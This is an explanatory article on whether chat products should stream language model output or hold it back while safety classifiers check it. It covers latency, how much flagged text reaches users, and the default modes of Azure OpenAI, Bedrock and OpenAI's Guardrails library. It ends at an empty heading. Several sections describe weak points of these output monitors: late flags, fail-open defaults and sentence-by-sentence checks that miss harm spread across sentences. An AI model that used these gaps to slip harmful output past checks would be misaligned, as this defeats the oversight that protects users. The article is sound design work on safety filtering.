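# Holding back or streaming language model output while it is checked for harm

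## Why chat products stream text and why checks need time

Streaming means sending a language model's answer to the user in pieces while the model is still writing the rest. ChatGPT, Claude and most other chat products do this. Many of the companies behind these products also run an automated check on the answer for harmful content, such as weapon instructions or encouragement of self-harm. The check takes time to run and works better when it has more of the answer, but streaming shows users the first words before there is much to check. A developer can show text early, in which case some users will see content that the check later flags, or hold the text back, which makes every user wait, including those whose answers are harmless.

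### From tokens to the screen

A language model writes in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters or three quarters of an English word, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. The model produces tokens one at a time. At each step it takes the user's request and everything it has written so far, works out how likely each possible next token is, picks one and adds it to the text. A check therefore cannot examine any part of the answer before the model has written it, and a model that writes 80 tokens a second needs five seconds to write an answer of 400 tokens.

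Developers can choose whether to receive tokens as the model generates them or wait for the complete output. According to OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a guide for programmers who use the company's models, the server by default waits for the entire output and sends it in one response. If the programmer turns streaming on, the server keeps the connection open and sends each piece as soon as it exists, in a small message called an event. WHATWG's *Server-sent events*, part of the HTML standard, specifies the browser feature that lets a web page receive such messages. In OpenAI's example, the output "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything!" arrives in twelve text events, most of them a single word, and the user's program prints them in order as they arrive.

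None of this makes the model write faster. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a guide from the chipmaker to its own checking software, separates the time to the first token from the gap between one token and the next. Streaming cuts the wait before the user sees anything and leaves the gap about where it was. Dragunov, Mikhalchuk and Razzhigaev (2026), in *Answering While You Type*, make a similar distinction: what a user experiences is the interval between sending a request and getting a usable response, and a developer can shorten that without speeding up the writing. (Their own proposal is more radical, and has the model start its answer before the user has finished typing.)

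### What a check makes of unfinished text

A check can be a list of forbidden words, a classifier trained to spot harmful text, or a second language model instructed to judge the first one's output. Checks usually compare a score with a cutoff. OpenAI's documentation for its moderation models describes a typical result: a yes-or-no flag, a list of harm categories, and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the text belongs in each category. The developer decides how to use the scores.

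Unfinished text is hard to check because the right verdict can change from one word to the next. Suppose a programmer asks how to restart a frozen program, and the answer begins "First, kill the child process". A child process is a program that another program has started, and killing it means stopping it. A cautious check that had only the first four words, "First, kill the child", would likely flag them, although the next word makes it clear that the instruction is harmless.

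Linguists know the same effect from "garden path" sentences, where a reader settles on one meaning and then has to revise it. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (2020) measures the effect in language software, partly by the share of a sentence that a system has seen before it commits to its final label. *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions* (2023) calls each change of a label an edit. In that research, an edit often causes little trouble because the software just overwrites its earlier guess. An edit is a bigger problem in a safety check, because somebody may have already shown the text or stopped the answer based on the earlier guess.

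A check can also make the opposite error, since harmful answers often begin with harmless-looking words. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) points out that words like "I", "The" and "This" open harmful and harmless answers alike, so they don't show which kind of answer will follow, and a check should not be trained to treat them as unsafe.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard, an openly available safety classifier, on about 1,200 answers. When WildGuard read whole answers, it reached an F1 score of 95.4%. F1 combines the share of harmful answers a check catches with the share of its flags that are right. On a set of this size, that score allows only about 50 errors in total, so WildGuard wrongly flagged at most about 7% of the harmless answers. When it read the same answers a sentence or clause at a time, it flagged 45% of the harmless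 ones at some point. Part of the increase comes from the way errors are counted, because one wrong flag anywhere makes the whole answer count as flagged, and a long answer gives many chances for one. The test set was also the researchers' own, and it includes the model's preliminary reasoning, which can dwell on risky matters before the model declines to help. Still, a developer who stops an answer at the first flag would cut off all of the harmless answers counted in that 45%.

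Better training can narrow the gap and reduce the amount of text a check needs. In *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers so that their successive predictions on a growing text agree with one another. On answers to school mathematics problems, these classifiers were better at telling promising attempts from unpromising ones after only a few tokens.

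Checks also take time to run. A check that uses context has to reread what came before. Guardrails AI's *How we rewrote LLM streaming to deal with validation failures* describes the simplest arrangement, in which the software checks A, then AB, then ABC as pieces A, B and C arrive. This keeps the context, but the work grows because the software repeatedly checks the same text. By default, Guardrails AI's tools wait for about a sentence of new text before each check. A single check can be quick on good hardware. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 36 milliseconds for theirs, and Kavumba and colleagues measured between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds for seven checks of different sizes.

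### Release and the five designs

Text is released when it leaves the control of the provider or developer and somebody can see it. Release is irreversible. A server can later tell the page to erase a paragraph, but even if the page does so, the user may already have read the paragraph, copied it or taken a screenshot. Yu and colleagues list this among the risks of their own system, noting that text released before a later verdict "cannot be withdrawn from the user". When NVIDIA's software finds a violation in a stream, it sends an error message over the same connection. NVIDIA warns that the offending text may already have gone out and leaves it to the developer to handle that.

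Everything therefore depends on what the developer does before release. The place where written text waits is a buffer, and there are five main ways of using one or doing without:

- **Full hold.** The whole answer waits in the buffer until the model has finished and the check has passed it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, which documents a free checking library, makes this the default and recommends it where compliance is critical.
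- **Chunked release.** The software cuts the answer into chunks of some tens or hundreds of tokens, or into sentences, and shows each chunk once it has passed.
- **Unbuffered streaming with a cutoff.** Text goes out at once while the check runs alongside. If the check flags something, the answer stops there, and what the user has already received stays on the screen.
- **Unbuffered streaming with later removal.** The text goes out at once here too, but after a flag the product erases the answer, often putting a short notice in its place.
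- **Selective hold.** Most answers stream freely. The system holds back only those where something about the request or the user has raised suspicion.

Some products offer more than one way to handle streamed output. For example, AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes one mode that buffers and scans chunks and another that sends them as soon as they are available.

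The choice of check can rule out some designs. When a developer asks OpenAI for moderation scores along with a streamed answer, the scores arrive only after the full output. They work for a product that holds back the whole answer until it is checked, but not for one that releases the answer in chunks and needs to check each chunk first.

### How long each design makes the user wait

We can roughly estimate how long a reader waits for the first text from four quantities: the writing speed v in tokens per second, the answer length T in tokens, the chunk length c in tokens, and the time g in seconds that one check takes. Counting from the moment the model starts to write, the wait is 1/v seconds for an unbuffered stream. With chunked release it is c/v + g, because the model must write a whole chunk and the check must pass it. With a full hold it is T/v + g, because the model must write the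 whole answer before the check.

A model that writes 80 tokens a second takes 5 seconds to write a 400-token answer (about 300 words). If a check takes 0.1 seconds, the user waits about 0.01 seconds for the first text when it streams without waiting for a check, 0.6 seconds when it is released in checked chunks of 40 tokens, and 5.1 seconds when the whole answer is held until it has been checked. Even an instant check would only cut the last wait to 5 seconds, so a developer who wants a shorter wait has to release text in smaller portions or use a faster model.

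The formulas leave out delays before the first token of the answer, such as the trip across the network. These delays can be long with models that reason before they answer because, as OpenAI explains, such models write reasoning tokens that don't appear in the answer. If the model in the example wrote 800 of these tokens first, every design would start ten seconds later, and users would hardly notice the difference between 0.01 and 0.6 seconds.

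The last word arrives after 5.0 seconds in an unbuffered stream and after 5.1 seconds with a full hold. Chunked release has ten chunks to check, and its finishing time depends on whether the model keeps writing during each check. If it does, only the last check adds time, and the answer is complete at 5.1 seconds. If it pauses for each check, the ten checks add a full second, and the answer takes 6.0 seconds. The formulas of Yu and colleagues for the two cases give these figures. A full hold therefore delivers the end of the answer no later than chunked release does, but the user starts reading four and a half seconds later.

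A selective hold adds little delay on average. If the system holds one answer in a hundred, the mean wait in the example is about 0.06 seconds. But the user whose answer is held waits 5.1 seconds, possibly over a harmless question, while the other ninety-nine notice no delay.

### How much flagged text gets out

Exposure is the flagged text that a user can see before the system stops or removes it. Suppose a check runs on an unbuffered stream every 40 tokens, and a harmful passage starts at the beginning of a chunk. The user has received all 40 tokens by the time the chunk is complete. The check then takes a tenth of a second, during which the server sends another 8. The user can therefore see up to about 48 tokens (c + vg), or 36 words.

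| Design | First visible text | What the user can see from the start of the flagged chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Full hold | 5.1 s | Nothing |
| Chunked release | 0.6 s | Nothing, but earlier chunks stay visible |
| Unbuffered, cut off | 0.01 s | Up to about 48 tokens, which stay on the screen |
| Unbuffered, removed later | 0.01 s | Up to about 48 tokens, until the removal |
| Selective hold | 5.1 s if held, otherwise 0.01 s | Nothing if held, otherwise as for unbuffered |

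The figure of 48 tokens applies only if the check detects the harm at its first opportunity. For each further chunk the check needs, another 40 tokens reach the user. If the check runs only at the end of the answer, the user of an unbuffered stream receives all 400 tokens before the check finishes.

Checking at every token makes the figure much smaller. Kavumba and colleagues calculate how many extra tokens go out during such a check by dividing the time of one check by the time the model takes to write one token, rounding up and subtracting one. The result is zero if the check takes less time than writing a token. This was true of all their checks, though the slowest took only slightly less time than the faster of their two models took to write a token.

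Cutting off a response and removing it differ partly in how long the reader can see the text. In the example, the verdict comes about 0.6 seconds after the first flagged token appears, long enough for an ordinary reader to take in two or three words. With immediate removal, most readers would read little of the flagged text, although a program recording the stream would have all of it. A cutoff leaves all 48 tokens on screen for as long as the reader wants.

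Chunked release can show the user part of a harmful response before the check flags it. If the check flags the fifth chunk, the first four, 160 tokens in all, are already on the screen. This is usually fine, but sometimes the harm builds up gradually. If a list of steps only becomes recognisable as harmful at step five, the user already has the first four steps.

A hold of any length blocks only the harmful text that the check catches. The streaming checks that Kavumba and colleagues tested on 813 harmful answers failed to flag 3.5% to 10.8% of them, depending on the check. If a check misses 5% of 1,000 harmful answers, each 400 tokens long and harmful from the first word, then 50 answers, or 20,000 tokens, reach users in full under every design. A full hold only delivers them five seconds late. Of the other 950 answers, unbuffered streaming with a cutoff would show users up to 45,600 tokens,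 while a full hold would show none.

Waiting may also reduce misses, since the check then has the complete answer. Kavumba and colleagues compile figures that suggest a modest gain. Across six test sets, the whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard, a family of openly available safety models, averages an F1 of 83.6, against 80.4 for the token-by-token version of the same size. Waiting does not eliminate false alarms either. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal to help with something harmful can trigger a flag because it discusses the harm, and advises developers against treating its scores as an automatic decision to block.

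## What waiting costs the reader or listener

In the 400-token example, the first words appear after 0.01 seconds with unbuffered streaming, 0.6 seconds with chunked release and 5.1 seconds with a full hold. Evidence on how people react to such waits is patchy, but most of it suggests that someone reading from the top would barely mind 0.6 seconds. The evidence on five-second waits is less clear. In some experiments, people judged answers to be better when they took longer to arrive.

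### The classic limits

Much of the advice on computer delays goes back to Miller's *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968). Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, estimated acceptable delays for seventeen kinds of exchange between a person and a computer. A key press should produce a reaction within 0.1 seconds. A routine request should get a reply within two seconds, because someone in the middle of a task is holding information in mind and may lose it while waiting. He expected performance to drop suddenly once a delay passed certain lengths, so a ten-second wait might be no better than a one-minute wait, because in both cases the person has started thinking about something else.

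Miller presented his figures as "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to test them on practised users doing real work. Designers now usually quote three limits associated with the usability expert Jakob Nielsen. According to UX Tigers, a user experience website, a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous. The blog post *response times* quotes Nielsen as saying that users notice a delay of up to about one second but keep their train of thought, and that after about ten seconds they want to do something else. By these limits, a delay of 0.6 seconds is fine, while one of 5.1 seconds interrupts the user's thinking but doesn't lose their attention altogether.

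Real chat products take longer to start replying than the example allows. The developers of Simple Chat, a tool for putting chatbots into online experiments, measured the delay with two recent models. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports that the first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without. The replies were short, roughly 100 words judging by how long they took to display, so waiting for the whole reply added only about a second. In the worst test condition, one in twenty streamed replies took more than 20 seconds to start.

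People are unlikely to notice a quick check added to a delay of a few seconds. Miller cited laboratory work in which people compared intervals of two to four seconds. Even with their full attention, they needed a difference of about 8% to judge correctly three times out of four. If a product already takes two seconds to respond, a check that adds 0.1 seconds makes the wait only 5% longer.

### Waiting for the first words

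*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a safety hold. In it, 240 people each did three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o's help. The server held the model's text for 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant, and then released it at 25 tokens a second.

The participants who waited longest, 20 seconds, didn't send fewer requests or report more frustration than the others. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 said the system seemed to be thinking or processing, and only 7% described the wait as frustrating or disruptive.

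This result favors holding text for a few seconds, but the participants had agreed to finish a set of tasks for four dollars, whereas someone with a quick question of their own can switch to another product. Each participant also experienced only one length of delay, so nobody could compare a fast version with a slow one. Since the shortest delay was two seconds, the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer 0.01 seconds to 0.6.

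Other research has found that waiting can either lower or raise people's opinion of a system. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews several earlier experiments. In one, by Efendić and colleagues, people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when it produced them slowly. In another, by Gnewuch and colleagues, a chatbot's delay had opposing effects on how human it seemed and on whether people wanted to use it, and these effects differed between novices and experienced users. The best-known result in favour of waiting is Buell and Norton's "labor illusion", in which visitors to a simulated travel site valued it more when they watched it search than when the same results came at once. But people's ratings tended to fall as the wait grew from 10 to 60 seconds, so the benefit came from seeing the work rather than from waiting longer.

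### Text that appears all at once

A full hold also prevents readers from watching the answer being written, unless the developer restores that effect. Chen and colleagues studied this on compar:IA, a public website run by the French culture ministry, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, the site saved money by sometimes replaying a stored answer when a visitor asked a question that the same model had already answered. The site chose at random between a replay and a fresh answer. The median time to finish was 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer and 0.3 seconds for a replay.

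When visitors compared a replay with a fresh text, the replay won only 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner. Chen and colleagues also looked at 265 stored texts that visitors had judged in both forms. These texts won 57% of their votes when visitors watched them appear and 29% when they arrived at once. Visitors were also more likely to call a text superficial or incorrect when it arrived at once, although the words were the same.

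A developer who holds an answer and then shows it all at once might get the same reaction. The comparison is imperfect because users of a full hold have already waited several seconds, whereas a replayed answer appeared almost immediately, often next to one that was still growing. Many of the repeated questions were also very short, such as one asking for the capital of France. Still, an easy remedy is to reveal the answer gradually once it has passed the check. The programmers of compar:IA had planned to do this, and their code split each stored answer into about fifteen pieces with short pauses, but a server fault shortened the pauses.

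A moderate pace seems to work best. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people text from imaginary writing tools at 160, 600 and 6,000 words a minute, and in two deliberately odd orders. People found 600 words a minute the most comfortable and rated the text best at that speed, though Chen and colleagues' review describes the effect on quality ratings as small. In another experiment in that review, by Jin and Gong, people accepted answers more readily when they came word by word than when they came line by line. Chunked release delivers text in jumps, about 30 words at a time in the running example, but the page can hide them by showing each chunk one word at a time while the next is on its way.

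### Do slow answers drive users away?

Chen and colleagues also looked at whether people asked a second question after a slow answer. Providers' computers are busier on some days than on others, so answers of the same length from the same model take different times to arrive. In 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, about 23% of visitors asked a second question. Doubling the time to the end of the first answer lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop came from very long waits. Among the fastest 80% of conversations, adjusted for length and model, speed hardly affected the share, even though typical waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

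The researchers found a different pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where the median reply took only six seconds. Most of the drop in follow-up messages came at the fast end. When the researchers sorted the replies by speed into ten groups, the share that drew another message was 1.4 percentage points lower in the second group than in the first, and 2.2 points lower in the last. This could mean that people used to quick answers react to small delays. The evidence is weaker for newer models. When the researchers used only the variation in reply time that came from busy servers, they couldn't distinguish the effect for GPT-4 and its successors from zero.

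Both data sets record when the last word arrived, so they are a poor guide to how a full hold affects readers. A full hold barely delays the last word, but it keeps readers waiting at an empty screen for the first. The compar:IA release also contains only completed answers, so it would miss visitors who left while waiting. And a person who stops asking questions may simply have got what they needed.

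We lack field data on how many users a chat product loses for each extra second before the first visible text. A company could find out by adding a delay for a random group of its users and counting how many leave during the wait or fail to return the next week. None of the experiments above does this. Customers' complaints about slow streams show that some people mind, but not how many. Any claim that a one-second hold would drive away a particular share of a product's users is therefore a guess.

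### Reading speed leaves time for checks

Models write much faster than people read. Zhou and colleagues cite a range of 200 to 400 words a minute for good adult readers. The model writes the 400-token answer in five seconds, but reading it at 240 words a minute takes 75 seconds.

With chunked release, a user reading from the top waits only once, for the first chunk. The first 40 tokens take 7.5 seconds to read, and the next 40 are ready after about 0.6 seconds. Even if the check took seven seconds per chunk, the reader wouldn't run out of text, but the wait for the first chunk would be painful. Developers could therefore use a short first chunk and longer ones afterwards. A first chunk of 10 tokens would appear after about 0.2 seconds and take 1.9 seconds to read, which is enough time for the model to write another 140 tokens and for a check to pass them. However, a check is more likely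 to misjudge such a short piece of text.

People like text to arrive somewhat faster than they read. In *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, Xiao and Yang (2025) recruited 200 people to read short passages as they streamed and adjust the speed until it felt comfortable. Six words a second was enough for 65% of them, and 13.2 words a second for 95%. Even 13.2 words a second, or about 790 a minute, is less than a quarter of the example model's 60 words a second. The results may understate the speed impatient readers want, because the researchers excluded people who always asked for more speed, judging that they probably weren't paying attention.

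A server could use this difference to run its checks. If it released text at 13 words a second, after two seconds the user would have about 26 words and the model would have written 120. The check could then cover nearly 100 words beyond those on the screen, and most readers would notice no delay. But the whole answer would take 23 seconds to appear, which would annoy anyone who wanted it sooner.

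Releasing text in chunks is fast enough even for people who skim it in order. Zhou and colleagues note that people can skim at two to four times the average reading speed. At four times 240 words a minute, a 40-token chunk still lasts nearly two seconds. People who jump straight to the end for a total or a recommendation have to wait for the model to finish under every design, so holding back the full output adds almost no delay for them.

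Code is similar if the user intends to copy the finished program. Xiao and Yang exclude code from their proposal for slower streaming because people who ask for code often want the complete result as soon as possible. But some programmers watch the code appear and stop the model when it misunderstands the task. A full hold prevents this. On a 2,000-token program, they would wait 25 seconds to discover a mistake they could have seen in the first line.

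How the text looks while it arrives makes no difference to software agents, which call a model repeatedly and act on its output. If an agent needs each complete answer before it can act, a full hold adds 5 seconds over 50 calls, while chunked release, the design that suits a human reader, adds 50 seconds if the model pauses for every check.

### Measuring the whole experience

The time to the first token doesn't measure later delays, and an average writing speed can hide a long pause in the middle. In *Andes*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024) propose a score that covers the whole answer. They start from an ideal timeline, in which the first token arrives by a target time and the rest arrive at the user's reading speed. They then work out when the user could read each token. Text that arrives early doesn't raise the score, because the user can't read it any faster.

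The quality of experience (QoE) score is QoE = 1 − D/W. D is the total, over all tokens, of how much later than its ideal moment the user reads each one. W is the total, over all tokens, of the time from each token's ideal moment to when the user actually reads the last token. The score is 1 if no token is late and 0 if none ever arrives.

Liu and colleagues use a target of 1.3 seconds for the first token and a reading speed of 4.8 tokens a second. With those values, releasing the 400-token answer in chunks scores a perfect 1, because the first chunk arrives at 0.6 seconds and the reader never runs out of text. A full hold makes every token 3.8 seconds late and scores about 0.92. For a 2,000-token answer, a full hold keeps the screen empty for 25 seconds but still scores about 0.90.

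That last figure shows a weakness of the measure when text is held back. By design, an early delay counts for less as the answer gets longer, on the assumption that the user is still there to read it. Miller's idea of sudden drops seems closer to what would happen in a 25-second silence, when many people would switch to another window. The measure is better at detecting pauses after the text has started, such as those caused by a check that can't keep up.

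*TokenFlow* (2025) defines a similar score, with a separate penalty for the time a reader spends waiting for more text. Tokens get full credit only if they arrive in time and don't pile up too far ahead of the reader. Both projects aim to share computing power better among users by slowing answers that are far ahead of their readers and starting others sooner. This can save users much more time than a safety check adds. When Liu and colleagues replayed an hour of real requests on a common serving system, users waited an average of 10.4 seconds for the first token, mostly because of queues.

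### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models make users wait even when there is no queue. In the earlier example, the wait was ten seconds. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the answer as starting at its first visible token, since the private reasoning is of no use to the person waiting.

When the model reasons for ten seconds before answering, the first text arrives at about 10.6 seconds with chunked release and 15.1 with a full hold. Laboratory work cited by Miller suggests that people notice a change in a wait of 6 to 30 seconds only if it is at least roughly 10% to 15%. Chunked release adds about 6%, so few users would notice it. A full hold adds about 50%, which they would notice, though Tan and colleagues found no drop in ratings between 9 and 20 seconds.

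Developers are also trying to show users something sooner. *PLANTAIN* (2025) describes models trained to write a short plan, show it to the user and then continue reasoning. This cut the time to the first visible response by more than 60%, and it lets users correct a wrong assumption early. The plan also needs checking, before the model has worked out its answer. There is plenty of time to check it while the model reasons, but the details of the plan don't exist yet.

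Some products show the model's reasoning or a version of it. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) commonly took a chatbot's thinking time as a sign of effort, and some who talked to an emotionally supportive chatbot felt that it was pausing to consider their needs. If the same display covered a safety hold, users would probably view the wait just as favorably, but they would be crediting the model for time spent on a check.

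### Speech

Voice assistants need to start replying sooner. People in conversation usually answer each other in under a second, according to research reviewed in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025). A gap of more than two seconds begins to feel unnatural, and after four seconds it can seem that communication has broken down.

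Maslych and colleagues tested the effect of response delays in virtual reality. Each participant spoke with nine computer-generated characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Some characters waited silently, some showed a loading icon with a sound, and some made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see...". Longer delays made the experience worse, especially beyond four seconds. The spoken fillers made the characters seem quicker to respond, while the loading icon made no significant difference. Spoken fillers are useful during a safety check because a developer can write them in advance, so they don't need to be checked when they are played.

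Once the assistant is talking, the check has even more time than it has with text. Liu and colleagues put listening speed at 3.3 tokens a second, so a 40-token chunk takes about 12 seconds to hear. But a mistake is harder to repair because the assistant can't erase a sentence the listener has already heard.

LiveKit's *LLM-Powered Content Filter* is a recipe for programmers who build voice assistants with the company's tools. The code collects the main model's text until it finds a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, then sends that sentence to a second model, which must reply "APPROPRIATE" or "INAPPROPRIATE". If the sentence passes, the code forwards it to text-to-speech software. If it fails, the assistant says "Content filtered." and stops. The second model checks each sentence on its own, so it would miss harm that only becomes clear across several sentences. The code also treats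 every full stop as the end of a sentence, so the second model could receive "Dr." without the name that follows.

LiveKit gives no timings, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. A first sentence of 20 tokens takes 0.25 seconds to write. If the moderator starts its one-word verdict as quickly as the models in the *Simple Chat* tests started their replies, the check adds another 0.55 to 2.04 seconds. The characters in the virtual-reality study needed at least 1.5 seconds to respond, so the listener would wait between 2.3 and 3.8 seconds in total. That is longer than feels natural and close to the delay at which Maslych and colleagues found that the experience suffered. Most of the added delay comes from using a general-purpose language model as the moderator. A small classifier like the one Yu and colleagues timed at 36 milliseconds would reduce the wait to about 1.8 seconds.

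## How Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock hold text by default

Many companies that offer a chatbot rent the model from a cloud service, which can also check its output. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock both use chunked release for streamed answers by default, but developers can switch to unbuffered streaming with a cutoff. OpenAI's free checking library, Guardrails, uses a full hold by default and also lets developers switch to unbuffered streaming.

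### Azure's default mode

Azure OpenAI gives businesses access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers and runs classifiers on each request and answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the main classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Optional classifiers look for known material such as song lyrics, articles and published code. The developer chooses which severity levels to block. In one of Microsoft's examples, the filter blocks text rated medium or high, so text rated low reaches the user no matter how long Azure holds it.

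When the developer turns on streaming, Azure collects the model's output in a buffer and runs the classifiers on it. If the text passes, Azure sends it as one chunk and starts filling the buffer again. If it fails, Azure withholds the chunk, sends an error signal and ends the stream.

When Azure OpenAI blocks an answer partway through, the earlier chunks have already been sent, and the developer has to decide what to do with the partial answer. The last message gives the reason the stream ended, which is "stop" for a finished answer, "length" for one that reached its maximum size and "content_filter" for a blocked one. The request still counts as successful, with status code 200. A program that checks only for failed requests would therefore treat the blocked answer as complete, and the user would see text that breaks off without explanation. Microsoft also charges for the tokens the model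 generated before the block.

A developer who wants Azure to hold the whole answer until it has been checked can leave streaming off. Azure then returns none of a flagged answer, except in rare cases when it returns part of a long one.

Microsoft describes the default streaming mode as fully vetting text before the user receives it, but this depends on the filter working. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the answer goes out unfiltered with an error note, "The contents are not filtered", according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. Microsoft advises developers to check for this note. Sending the answer anyway keeps customers' products running when the filter fails, but a user can wait for a check and still receive unchecked text. Microsoft's example is an answer sent in one piece, where a program can read the note before it displays anything.

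### The Asynchronous Filter

Azure's other mode, the Asynchronous Filter, sends each token as soon as the model generates it and runs the classifiers separately. Their results arrive in the same stream, in messages that contain no text. Each message includes the ratings, the character positions of the passage they apply to, and a check offset, which marks how far Azure has finished checking.

Microsoft publishes two real streams from this mode. In one, the user asks "What is color?" and the first ratings cover characters 44 to 198. The last ratings arrive after the message marking the end of the model's output, so a program that stops reading at that message would miss the ratings for the end of the answer.

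In the other, the user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model streams them. Azure then sends a message rating the text safe for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, then a second message that flags it as protected material and ends the stream. The flagged passage runs from character 65 to character 1,056, so the user had received nearly a thousand characters of it before the flag arrived.

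That is about the most Microsoft allows for, since it guarantees a signal within "a ~1,000-character window" of the violating content if the filter detects the violation. A thousand characters is about 250 tokens, or 190 words, which the example model writes in about three seconds. The earlier example, with a check every 40 tokens, exposed at most about 48 tokens. Many chat answers are shorter than 190 words, so a user could receive the whole answer before the flag arrives.

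### What the developer has to build

Azure stops the stream after a flag, but it can't take back text the developer's program has already displayed. Microsoft's *Content streaming* strongly recommends that developers read the ratings and add their own safeguards, such as redacting flagged text. When text that should have been blocked appears briefly before it is flagged, Microsoft says the mode is working as designed and tells developers either to add code that removes the text or to go back to the default.

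To remove flagged text, the program has to keep a copy of what it has shown, keep listening for flags after the model has finished, and find the flagged passage on the page. Azure counts positions from the start of the user's prompt, so the program must convert them into positions in the answer. The positions are also approximate, so erasing the whole answer is safer than cutting out one sentence.

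If the page erases the text as soon as the flag arrives, someone reading 240 words a minute reads only about 12 words in the three seconds before the flag. Without erasure, up to 190 words stay on the screen.

Microsoft recommends the default for products that need maximum safety or can't remove text once it has been shown, such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It recommends the asynchronous mode when low latency is critical and the developer can redact text and has other safety controls. Its examples are internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Writing assistants are the less obvious example, since they may well serve the public and fiction can contain a lot of violence and sex.

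The asynchronous mode can also affect a company's legal protection. *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* describes Microsoft's promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over the models' output if they have put the required safeguards in place. That promise might not cover text that Azure flags as protected only after releasing it. A company whose assistant streamed the "Hey Jude" lyrics might have to defend itself if the rights holder sued. This gives companies a financial reason to keep the buffer for copyright, but Microsoft attaches no comparable penalty to the late flagging of violent or self-harm content.

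In 2024 the mode was a preview for customers whom Microsoft had approved for modified content filtering. By 2026 it was open to all customers, and anyone with permission to change a company's filter settings could turn it on.

### Bedrock's two modes

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from several companies through Bedrock. Bedrock's checks, called guardrails, run by default in synchronous mode, in which Bedrock collects one or more pieces of the answer, scans them and then sends them on. AWS credits this mode with "better accuracy" because every piece is scanned before the user sees it. Scanning first should mean that users see less harmful text, but it isn't evidence that the classifiers make fewer mistakes.

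Developers turn on the asynchronous mode with one extra setting in their request. Bedrock then sends each piece immediately, scans in the background, and blocks later pieces once it finds something inappropriate. The description of this mode gives no figure like Microsoft's 1,000 characters, so developers can't work out in advance how much flagged text a user might receive.

The asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information. Masking replaces a detail such as a phone number with a placeholder and lets the rest of the answer through, which is often better than blocking the whole answer. But the software has to mask the text before the user sees it, and asynchronous mode sends the text without waiting for the check to finish. A bank that relies on masking to keep account numbers out of its assistant's answers therefore needs the synchronous mode.

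Developers who build agents on Bedrock can also choose how often the check runs. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters, about 12 tokens or nine words, and a minimum of one character. With a longer interval, the answer arrives in larger chunks and Bedrock calls the guardrail less often. In AWS's example, an interval of three splits "Hello, I am an agent" into six chunks, with one break inside the word "agent".

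With the default interval, the example model would fill the first chunk in 0.16 seconds. If a check took 0.1 seconds, the first text would appear after about 0.26 seconds. The 400-token answer would need 32 checks, which would add 3.2 seconds to the total if the model paused for each one. An interval of 200 characters would reduce this to eight checks and 0.8 seconds, but the first text would take about 0.73 seconds to appear because the model would have to write a longer chunk first.

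In its description of the setting, AWS doesn't say whether each check also includes the text before it. If it doesn't, the guardrail checks nine words at a time without their context, which makes misses and false alarms more likely.

These numbers apply only if the developer turns on streaming for the agent's final response. AWS leaves streaming off by default, so the agent delivers that response in one piece.

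### OpenAI's Guardrails library

OpenAI's library runs on the developer's side and wraps calls to the model. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, developers can attach checks before the request goes to the model, while the model is working on it, and once the output is finished. The built-in checks include tests for personal data and invented facts, and some of them call paid OpenAI services. Such a check may well take longer than the 0.1 seconds in the running example, which would lengthen the default full hold.

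With streaming on, the checks on the user's request still run first. The answer then goes straight to the user while the output checks run in parallel, and OpenAI warns that violating text "may briefly appear". How long it stays visible depends on the developer's code, because when a check finds a violation, the library only raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program. OpenAI recommends this mode for low-risk products where speed is important. The library has no mode that checks and releases the answer in chunks, so its only alternative to holding the full answer is to show text before it has been checked.

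A developer who streams text first and checks it afterwards needs to keep flagged text out of the stored conversation as well as clear it from the screen. Chat programs send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, so any flagged text left in it returns to the model on every later turn. OpenAI advises adding messages to the stored conversation only after they have passed the check.

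If a check can't run, for instance because the developer gave it an invalid model name, the library also lets the text through by default and reports that it found no violation. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode and offers a strict mode that raises an error instead. The default is riskier here than on Azure in one respect. An outage of Azure's filter ends when Microsoft repairs it, but a mistyped name would disable the check on every answer until somebody noticed. Until then, users would still wait through the full hold without being protected by it.

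### What developers complain about

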